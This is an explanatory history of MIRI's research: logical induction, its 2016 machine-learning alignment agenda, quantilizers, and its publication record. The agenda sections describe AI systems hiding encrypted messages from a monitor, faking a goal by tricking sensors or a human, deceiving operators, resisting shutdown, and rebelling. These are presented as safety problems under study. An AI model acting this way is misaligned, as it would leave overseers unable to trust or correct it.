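Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process produces the theorem on day 20, the trader has risked at most $9.50 before then. From that day, each share is certainly worth $1. By day 100 the trader is $50 ahead, and its gains keep growing without limit.

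Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so a portfolio's value cannot depend on shares paying out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value it in every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" to all statements that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems proved so far true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total, and the process then proves "φ or ψ". At least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

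Let W(Hₙ) be the value in world W of all the trader's cash and shares after day n. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

$$\{\,W(H_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A trader that stakes $10, then $100, then $1,000 and so on might win without limit, but it does not exploit the market because its possible losses have no limit either. Prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a *logical inductor*.

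### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion for any deductive process. The main difficulty is that traders respond to the prices, while the prices must account for those responses. For example, Gödel's methods make it possible to write the statement "my own price on day n is below 50 cents" in arithmetic. If traders buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price balances the market. The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

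On day n the algorithm does four things:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficiently computable ones. The list consists of every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and a program that misses its limit does not trade that day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could push a copy's losses past its budget in any plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.
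3. It adds all the orders together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day in any world. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities for day n.

Suitable prices always exist. For a single statement, let T(p) be the number of shares the combined trader orders at price p, and look for a price that satisfies

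$$p=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p+T(p))\big).$$

Because T is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution for any finite number of statements at once. At the solution's prices, the trader either orders nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm tries fractions one after another until it finds prices close enough to the solution.

A market with only two traders shows how the prices learn. The numbers are invented. Each trader has a budget of $1, and A has twice the weight of B. Each day brings a new statement of the same kind. At price p, A orders 10(0.7 − p) shares and B orders 10(0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. So A buys below 70 cents and B sells above 40. Their combined order is

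$$2\times 10(0.7-p)+10(0.4-p)=18-30p,$$

which is zero at 60 cents. At this price B sells two shares for $1.20. If the deductive process then proves the statement, B owes $2 and has lost 80 cents of its dollar.

On the second day B can risk only 20 cents more. A sale at price p loses 1 − p if the statement is true, so B sells 0.2/(1 − p) shares. The market balances when

$$20(0.7-p)=\frac{0.2}{1-p},$$

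at about 67 cents. If the process proves this statement too, B has used up its budget and stops trading, and the price on the third day is 70 cents. If the process had refuted the first statement, A would have lost 60 cents, and the second price would have been about 55 cents. Traders that spot real patterns keep their influence over the prices, while those that lose money lose it.

The proof that no trader can exploit the full market is short. The combined trader can gain at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … dollars, or $1, and the budgets and weights ensure that all the copies together can lose it at most $2. Suppose the copy of the tenth trader with a $3 budget has gained G dollars. Its weight is 2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192, so the combined trader has gained at least G/8,192 − 2 dollars. That must be less than $1, so G is less than $24,576. Every other copy has a similar ceiling, and any trader that could exploit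 the market could also do so with some finite budget, so no trader can exploit it. But the ceiling doubles with each place down the list, so a trader that has found a real pattern but comes thousandth could profit from it for a very long time before the prices had to reflect it.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property of logical inductors in much the same way, by showing that if the prices lacked that property, some fairly simple trader could make unlimited money.

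The first theorem is that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and make at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day for a 5-cent profit. If φ and ψ cannot both be true but their prices do not add up to the price of "φ or ψ", a trader can buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

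Demski's program of 2012 was also coherent in the limit. What is new is that logical inductors learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down quickly,

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to 1,$$

no matter how long the proofs are. Consider prg again, and suppose that arithmetic cannot prove in general that it outputs only 0, 1 or 2. Each single case is still provable, by running the program. If the run for input n takes 2ⁿ days, the deductive process confirms the 50th case after about 10¹⁵ days. A logical inductor that has learned the pattern by then gives it a probability near 1 on day 50. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

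Another theorem covers the digits of π. If the statements in a sequence are true with frequency p, and no method available to the traders can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too quickly for anyone to calculate the digits in time. If those digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor learns to assign a 10% probability to each being a 7. A stronger version of the theorem applies to batches of linked claims.

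Logical inductors also respect relations between statements, which was the subject of *Inductive Coherence*. If exactly three out of every seven statements in some pattern are true, their seven probabilities approach a total of 3, even when nobody can yet tell which three. The criterion implies inductive coherence and is much stronger, so it covers both halves of the April problem. The traders make this possible because each one enforces a small regularity, and the prices have to satisfy all of them. Unlike a forecaster, a trader does not need an opinion about what is true. For example, a trader that notices that φ and "not φ" together cost 90 cents can buy both and gain 10 cents without knowing what φ means.

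*Calibration* means that statements given a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time. If a logical inductor gives statements probabilities near 80% on infinitely many days, and the share of those statements that are true converges, that share converges to about 80%. With batches like those in the earlier example, the share may never converge. The theorem then guarantees only that it will keep returning to about 80%, and it may be far from 80% in between.

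A logical inductor's probabilities for statements that its theory can neither prove nor refute converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it learns to expect no contradiction in any proof of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable function f. The limiting probabilities also predict sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor, so the same reasoner can handle evidence about the world.

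### Trust in its own later beliefs

The statement about its own price would break a market of discontinuous traders, but it is harmless in a logical inductor. For day n, the statement might be "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly lower, the statement would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly higher, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. For similar reasons, a logical inductor learns to be accurate about its own current probabilities, with an error that shrinks over time.

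It also learns to trust its future probabilities. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

Even if a logical inductor considers φ unlikely today, its probability for φ, conditional on its giving φ more than 95% next year, is at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding kind of self-trust for formal proof. The precise inequality uses a gradual threshold because a sharp one would make it false for statements about the reasoner's own future probabilities.

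This theorem was the most direct progress on the Löbian obstacle, but it covers only the beliefs of one algorithm that keeps running. A machine that builds a successor also has to trust a different design and the actions that design will choose, and logical inductors do not choose actions.

### What it leaves out

When MIRI announced the paper on 12 September 2016, it described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". Each day the algorithm has to run a growing number of traders and then search blindly for prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compared them to Solomonoff's predictor, which is also impractical, but its basic method of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is common in statistics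 and machine learning.

A more serious limit is that the criterion doesn't guarantee good probabilities on any particular day. "Logical Induction" proves that changing the probabilities on finitely many days never affects whether the criterion holds. Someone could set every probability to 0 on the 23rd day, or for the first billion days, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

No program can calculate in general how long it takes a theorem's price to rise above a given level and stay there. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any level such as 99%, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were a theorem. You could then test a statement by searching for a proof while watching for its price to be below any level after the day calculated for that level. The price of an unprovable statement settles below 1, so one search or the other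 would always end. This would decide which statements are theorems, and no program can do that.

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that various researchers had wanted from a good reasoner. Its algorithm has the first 12. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it so that a program can compute the probabilities and no efficient bookmaker can exploit them, and the other ten properties follow from these two. This is good evidence that the criterion of resisting exploitation captures something general, though they acknowledged that people could disagree about properties that hold only in the limit or with slowly shrinking errors.

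Of the remaining five, one is impossible to combine with the others. Gaifman had wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general statement after seeing every instance of it, but no program can do this and also be coherent in the limit. The algorithm also does not run efficiently, and it cannot decide which questions are worth its time. An agent that has to act by a deadline needs to do both. For the last two, Garrabrant and colleagues described it as unclear whether old evidence can properly support a new theory and whether a logical inductor gives sensible answers about impossible situations. Functional decision theory needs such answers.

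### Reception and later use

The paper attracted attention outside MIRI within weeks. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a "major 130-page paper" that directly addressed a question his blog's readers had often raised. Aaronson had argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty must consider how much computing a problem takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues credited that argument as an inspiration for restricting the traders to polynomial time. A favourable outside review of logical induction contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to make its larger grant in 2017.

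The first follow-up results appeared on MIRI's research forum. The October newsletter (MIRI, 2016) lists four, including one that, according to its title, shows that the set of logical inductors is not convex. This means that a weighted average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

In July 2017, a shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), presented the criterion and main theorems without proofs. It omits the five properties that the algorithm lacks or may lack and calls the result a partial solution. It also concedes that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A person can see that the price of a statement has risen, but the reason lies in the combined orders of a huge number of traders. This matters because MIRI wanted people to understand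 why a machine reasons as it does.

Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical inductors to replace perfectly rational reasoners in theoretical models, for example in game theory. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer took a step in this direction in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Their agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised rewards materialize. Such an agent learns to value a bet on a distant digit of π at its average payoff. The paper also identifies which strategies several such agents can settle on when they play one another. Like the theorems of 2016, these results describe long-run behavior.

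## What did the second agenda, on machine learning, propose?

While Garrabrant's group was finishing logical induction, half of MIRI's research team moved to a different programme. MIRI (2016) announced on 4 May that Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. In the first agenda, MIRI had taken no position on when general AI would arrive or what form it would take. In the new programme, researchers would study what would follow if methods similar to the machine learning of 2016 were enough to produce it. MIRI thought that recent progress in deep learning made this plausible, and its slides for an August workshop added that general AI might arrive within 20 years.

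In 2014 Soares had doubted that existing AI systems were close enough to general intelligence for experiments on them to matter later. The new programme was a hedge in case he was wrong. MIRI also expected it to lead to more collaboration, because AI researchers could see its relevance more easily than that of logical uncertainty or game theory. It concentrated on *task AI*, which carries out limited instructions, rather than on a machine meant to improve the world over the long term. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) added Armstrong and Carey to the list of people working on the programme. Soares expected "modest progress" from the group in 2016.

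*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) came out in July. It gives the example of a team that asks an AI system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would welcome a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but not a plan to cover the planet with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. Better learning does not by itself produce the first kind of plan. A program that learns a video game by maximising its score may discover a glitch that gives unlimited points, and a more capable program is more likely to find one. Taylor and colleagues therefore rejected any method that works only because the system has not yet found a strategy that would make the method fail.

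### Systems that ask, imitate and report

Three of the agenda's eight problems concern systems that act less independently. One of them, *inductive ambiguity identification*, carries over from the first agenda. For example, a program that has seen tanks only on cloudy days should ask about a tank in sunshine.

One existing method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, does this by keeping a list of candidate rules. It classifies a picture only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. If there are ten rules and one is correct, every answer eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the program asks at most nine questions and never makes a mistake. The guarantee does not hold if none of the rules is correct, and in 2016 efficient versions existed only for simple kinds of rule.

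*Robust human imitation* means building a system that does what a trusted person would do after some thought. To train a system to answer questions this way, programmers could train a second system to distinguish its answers from a person's, and reward the first for fooling the second. But if the second system can judge grammar but not content, the first learns only to write grammatical answers. Imitation may also be inefficient, because copying an engineer who is designing a jet engine might require a detailed model of the engineer's mind, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

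*Informed oversight* is the problem of helping a person judge what a system has done. A program that writes novels might plagiarise one, and a reader much more intelligent than the program could still miss it. Taylor and colleagues give a stronger example. One system draws cats, and another checks the pictures for secret messages. The first can encrypt a message so that it looks like random noise in a picture's finest details. The checker cannot detect it without the recipient's private key, however intelligent it is. Christiano had suggested training a system to report on each action, for example by listing the books a novel borrows from. Nobody knew what such a report should contain if the system might misbehave in ways its designers had not considered.

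### Goals for systems that act alone

People cannot supervise everything, so the agenda also covers systems that pursue goals by themselves. *Generalizable environmental goals* are goals about the world rather than about the system's sensors. Suppose programmers want a system to put a sandwich in a room, and they train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system could satisfy all three without a sandwich by using a printed photograph, a rock of the right weight and a trick played on the person.

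Taylor and colleagues sketched a solution. The system describes each state S of the world by a short list of features φ(S), and scores it by its distance from a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich:

$$U(S)=-\lVert\varphi(S)-\varphi(G)\rVert$$

If the features have to predict what the system would observe after further actions, the photograph gets a low score, because moving the camera would expose it. But the system could also disconnect the camera and feed itself a simulation in which every later observation fits a real sandwich. A possible remedy is to allow only features that change slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still look around the room and find no sandwich, so its state is far from G. Because the features change slowly, its state just after entering would also be far from G. Taylor and colleagues had not yet formalized or tested the idea.

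*Conservative concepts* would stop a system from meeting its goal with strange borderline cases. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and is asked for more might make tiny ones, which are cheap and still count as screwdrivers. If its concept were too narrow, it would accept only perfect copies of its examples, which it cannot make. MIRI distinguished this from ambiguity identification using the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks whether cats are food, while a robot with conservative concepts assumes they are not.

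An *impact measure* would penalise unnecessary side effects. For example, a system building a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials. Armstrong and Ben Levinstein had proposed measuring impact by comparing the predicted future if the system acts with the predicted future if it does nothing. This comparison also counts good effects, so the system could reduce its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out. Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would also exempt harmful consequences, such as the collapse of a badly built house.

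*Averting instrumental incentives* includes the shutdown problem. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would also remove an agent's reasons to gather resources, deceive its operators or run extra computations on other machines, but they did not have one. They suggested designing a system that treats itself as flawed and so defers to people, but its calculation of how it might be flawed could also be wrong.

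### Mild optimisation

The remaining problem, *mild optimisation*, is how to make a system achieve its goal well enough without trying as hard as possible. Bostrom had suggested an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold. But if the agent is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan.

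Taylor had proposed a more precise answer in 2015, the *quantilizer*. According to MIRI's summary of her paper, it starts from a distribution γ of ordinary actions, for example the actions a person might take, each with the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random. Its probability of taking action a is

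$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The best actions have a total probability of q under γ, so dividing by q makes their new probabilities add up to 1. (An action on the boundary counts in part.)

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative and which the utility function may leave out entirely. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

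$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,E_\gamma[c].$$

With q = 0.01 and a baseline harm of 0.001, the expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

Suppose an investment firm's AI ranks trading plans by profit, and one in every 1,000 plans that human traders would come up with crashes the market. In the worst case, that plan is also the most profitable, so a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best ten plans in every 1,000, so it would choose that plan one time in ten. The designers need to know that ordinary plans are rarely harmful, but not which plan is dangerous or even that market crashes are the danger.

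Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy with this guarantee. If the designers know only the average harm under γ, all of that harm might come from a single action. The guarantee therefore requires that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. A quantilizer gets the most utility within that limit because it raises the probability of the best actions as far as the limit allows.

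The method suits tasks that people sometimes do well by chance. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound allows a million times the ordinary harm. Taylor and colleagues said the main problem was choosing the distribution. The distribution has to be safe to sample from, yet good enough that its top 1% usually solves the task.

Quantilizers can also fail when they make repeated decisions. If a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, a person who takes each step one time in ten causes it once in 1,000 tries. But if each step also has the highest expected utility at the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all three every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how the harms of separate steps combine. Its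 algorithm finds the right policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilisation on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and a faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard method, Q-learning, spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent chose at random among tiles whose displayed reward met a threshold. With four goal tiles, an agent that divides its time equally among them and the faulty tile earns an average of 4 × 0.9/5 = 0.72, while an agent that stays on the faulty tile earns 0. Over 100 runs, the quantilising agent earned much more true reward than Q-learning, though its results varied much more. The best threshold depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer might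 not know.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A month before the agenda appeared, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published their own list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, Olah and two of their co-authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, were the four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers that year. The other two authors were John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.

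"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects), or disable its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking about every object (scalable oversight). While learning, it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in offices might also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

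The table shows how the topics correspond, mostly by MIRI's own reckoning. Some of the matches are rough.

| Second agenda | *Concrete Problems* | 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Distributional shift | Ambiguity identification |
| Robust human imitation | None | None |
| Informed oversight | Scalable oversight | None |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking | Realistic world models |
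| Conservative concepts | None | None |
| Impact measures | Side effects | Domesticity (having little effect on the world) |
| Mild optimisation | None | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | None, though it mentions shutdown | Corrigibility |
| None | Safe exploration | None |

The two 2016 lists were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI credited Christiano with many of the initial ideas for its agenda and thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussions.

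Even when the two groups covered the same topic, they often had different problems in mind. Amodei and colleagues worried that detailed human feedback is too expensive to give often, while Taylor and colleagues worried that a system might deceive the people giving it. On side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for having influence, measured by how precisely its actions control the world. By this measure, they noted, a button that cuts power to a million homes would give the robot little influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

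Amodei and colleagues also wanted work that researchers could start at once. For each problem they proposed experiments, such as having an agent move a block past vases, arranged differently each time, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. Taylor and colleagues proposed a few tests, including games with deliberate glitches that a mild optimiser should not exploit, but mostly described new theoretical questions. Amodei and colleagues thought that arguments about superintelligence could become "unnecessarily speculative", and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs. According to MIRI, its first agenda started with the least understood problems, *Concrete Problems* started with those that applied most directly to existing systems, and its second agenda fell between them.

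*AI Safety Gridworlds* soon provided small test environments for four of the five practical problems. Two standard learning algorithms maximised the observed reward quite well, but they failed where that reward differed from what the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with the difference.

### The decline in 2017

MIRI's agenda produced much less. The quantilizer was older than the agenda, and Carey's study of a machine with a sign error mainly showed how an existing proposal could fail. MIRI's February 2017 newsletter lists a new paper by Critch on how an agent's priorities should shift over a series of decisions, but the paper doesn't closely fit any of the eight topics. The newsletter also lists a forum post about a machine that pursues instrumental goals on its user's behalf. Later that month Taylor published *Using Machine Learning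 to Address AI Risk* (MIRI, 2017), a general survey of the problems based on a talk she had given the year before.

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares rated progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI counted most of the second agenda's work under error tolerance and value specification. Soares had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but gave them a 1 and a 2. He gave logical uncertainty and naturalized induction a 5 together. For 2017 he predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification, based on the hours MIRI planned to spend on them and how easy he thought progress would be.

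Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the three researchers who had moved to the programme in May 2016, had left by July 2017. Taylor had already turned to studying, with Eisenstat and Garrabrant, how a reasoner like Solomonoff's might give rise to "misaligned subagents", parts that pursue goals of their own. MIRI said this work did not fit well under any of the first agenda's topics, though it was closest to naturalized induction.

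The strategy post did not announce the end of the second agenda. MIRI said its senior staff now expected general AI sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any large conceptual advance. Its researchers thought general AI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. An earlier arrival made it more likely that general AI would resemble existing machine learning, which was a reason to do more work like that in the second agenda.

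MIRI instead planned to do new exploratory research and keep it private until at least late 2017. The results might help others build general AI faster, and privacy would save researchers from weighing that risk for each result. MIRI was still interested in machine learning and was hiring software engineers to test related safety ideas. That winter, *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) described its work as new directions alongside agent foundations. Donors could not tell how much of the second agenda continued in the private work.

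An outside reviewer of AI safety charities had thought MIRI's turn to machine learning was a mistake. In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), the reviewer concluded that the turn had changed less than expected, because most of MIRI's published research was still on agent foundations.

### The problems since then

Research on the shutdown problem continues, including Nayebi's 2025 design for corrigible agents and further work on Thornley's theorem in 2026. Mild optimisation closely resembles a method commonly used to train chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes this resemblance but considers Taylor's optimality theorem the more important part of her work.

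The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of how much more likely the model's answers have become, so it can stay small even when one answer becomes far more likely. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, and all the others shrink in proportion, the penalty is about 1.06. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q ≈ 0.35 and cannot make any answer more than about three times as likely.

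*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a training method that comes closer. It replaces an answer's reward with its rank r among the original model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the ideal result of training, the answer's probability is multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where β sets how strongly the training favours high ranks. With β = 0.1 only the best 23% of answers become more likely, and with β = 0.01 only the best 5%. The largest possible increase is about 1/β, so Taylor's bound applies with β in place of q. In practice this holds only as far as training reaches the ideal, and the bound is useful only if the original model rarely does harm.

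Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a different kind of restraint in *Risk-Averse AIs*. An AI would value each additional resource less than the last, so it would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility were the square root of the money, the certain payment would have a utility of 6.3 and the gamble an expected utility of 5. Even a misaligned AI of this kind might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. Unlike a quantilizer, it would still maximise expected utility. In an online discussion of the proposal, a Forethought co-author called quantilizers "a cool idea" but considered how to train one an open problem.

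## Where were the papers published, and how did they fare in peer review?

MIRI published the second agenda as an in-house technical report, without review by a journal or conference. It had published more than half of its 2014 technical papers the same way, but did so less often each year after that. The table classifies the technical papers from 2014–2017 on MIRI's publications list, partly using MIRI's *Revisions*, an incomplete record of later versions.

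| Year | Refereed conference | Workshop | Journal or book | arXiv only | In-house only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2015 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 2016 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 39 |

Each paper counts once, in the year under which MIRI lists it and in the column for the most formal outlet it reached. From most to least formal, the outlets are journal or book, conference, workshop, arXiv (a public archive where researchers post papers without peer review) and in-house report. A paper and its shortened version count as one, so *Logical Induction* counts once, as a conference paper, although it has three entries on MIRI's list and the full version with proofs is only on arXiv. The two 2014 papers by the same six authors on programs that use proofs to cooperate count separately,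 as they do on MIRI's list.

The table omits nine entries that are not technical research, such as forecasts, historical case studies and a bibliography. Four of the nine are journal articles from 2014, so including them would overstate how much of MIRI's technical research reached journals. By the end of 2017, none of the 39 technical papers had appeared in a journal, and only the first agenda had appeared in a book. Four more papers appeared in journals or books between 2018 and 2020.

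### The venues

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the choice of conference matters. Four of MIRI's ten conference papers went to the AGI conferences, small annual meetings on artificial general intelligence that began in 2008 and where MIRI had published before its change of strategy. Springer prints the proceedings, but most AI researchers work outside this community and give the meetings little weight. Even a specialist could overlook a paper there. One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers said that an idea of Fallenstein's had never appeared in peer-reviewed work, and Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, pointed out that it had passed peer review for the 2014 AGI conference.

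The conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which dates from the 1980s and specialises in probabilistic reasoning, is the most prestigious AI conference where MIRI published. Both of MIRI's UAI papers date from 2016 and depended on outside researchers. Leike, then at the Australian National University, was the first author of the paper on the grain of truth problem, which he wrote with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI. Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of Oxford wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* without any of MIRI's full-time researchers, though Armstrong was a paid MIRI associate.

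The other conference papers went to four different meetings:

- Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) is the main annual conference on software that helps people construct formal proofs. It is narrow, but its reviewers are experts in exactly the subject of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Kumar was a major contributor to the theorem prover they used.
- Logic, Rationality and Interaction (LORI) brings together logicians, philosophers and computer scientists. Its organisers call it a workshop, but it publishes refereed proceedings. It took a five-page version of *Reflective Oracles* in 2015.
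- Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) has met every two years since the 1980s and is small but well regarded among logicians, economists and computer scientists who study knowledge and games. It accepted the short version of *Logical Induction* in 2017, the best result for a paper written entirely by MIRI's own researchers.
- The AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society was new when Carey presented his paper there in 2018.

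All six workshop papers appeared at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the largest in the field. The main conference is very competitive, but its workshops are meant for early work and discussion, and a workshop paper counts for much less. Five of the six, including *Corrigibility* and Taylor's paper on quantilizers, were in workshops on ethics. Those workshops drew people already interested in the social side of AI, so acceptance is weak evidence of how specialists in learning algorithms would have judged the mathematics.

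Two of the journals are highly respected in their fields. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's work on programs with limited resources in 2019, three years after he posted it on arXiv. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also took about three years to reach a journal. Soares was first author when it went to the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a philosophy meeting, in March 2017, and Levinstein, a professional philosopher, was first author when the two published it in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020. MIRI also lists a paper by Kosoy and Alexander Appel as forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

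### Rejections

Rejections rarely become public, and that of *Functional Decision Theory* did only because its referee, Schwarz, published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz thought the theory was wrong but did not count this against publication, because published papers rarely convince him either. He asked whether the paper made a significant point, was clearly written, placed itself correctly in the existing literature and gave coherent arguments for its main claims, and he found that it met only the first of these standards.

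Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse two questions, what would happen if an agent took a certain action and what would happen if their theory recommended it. Suppose an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem can see that a box is empty. In ordinary English, if the agent took that box it would get an empty box, whatever the theory recommends. Schwarz wanted them to drop their claims about the first question and define the theory by the second alone. He also doubted that they could easily adapt an existing theorem that derives causal decision theory from basic conditions on preferences, as they had stated. A rewrite could have answered these objections, at least in part, but the paper is still only on arXiv.

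Soares mentioned some less public reviews in an email to Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, before it sent out MIRI's papers for assessment. He expected most outside reviewers to give responses like "the IJCAI reviews". They would find a paper fairly well written and mathematically correct, but would not be sure whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or what use it had. IJCAI is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main general conferences. Soares did not name the paper or say whether it was accepted. The only IJCAI entry on MIRI's list for these years is *The Value Learning Problem*, which was presented at a 2016 ethics workshop rather than in the main programme and has no theorems that a reviewer could call correct. MIRI probably submitted a mathematical paper that IJCAI did not accept, though this is an inference.

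Referees did not check the papers that stayed on arXiv. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from eight academics in 2016, and one reviewer found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor supplied the missing steps.

### Who used the papers

Where a paper was published is a poor guide to whether other researchers built on it. *Corrigibility* appeared only at a workshop, but Holtman, Thornley, Goldstein and Robinson, and Nayebi have all worked on the problem it described. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer built on *Logical Induction* in 2023. The two UAI papers also led to later work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test environment for safe interruption, and a 2025 paper extended the solution to the grain of truth problem. Little visible work has followed from the papers at the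 AGI conferences.

Most of this later research is about AI safety. Influence on the older fields is harder to see, particularly in decision theory, where MIRI had hoped for it. MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that academic decision theorists had said little about the theory in public, and mentioned only one piece as an exception.

### Was the record slender?

During MIRI's 2016 appeal, Gregory Lewis called its publication record "fairly slender" and thought its achievements were not in proportion to its funding. He accepted that MIRI did not aim at conventional academic success, but argued that outsiders struggle to recognise unusual insights until they lead to good papers, esteem from other researchers or work with industry. He found the UAI papers encouraging, though he noted that Armstrong's main support came from Oxford.

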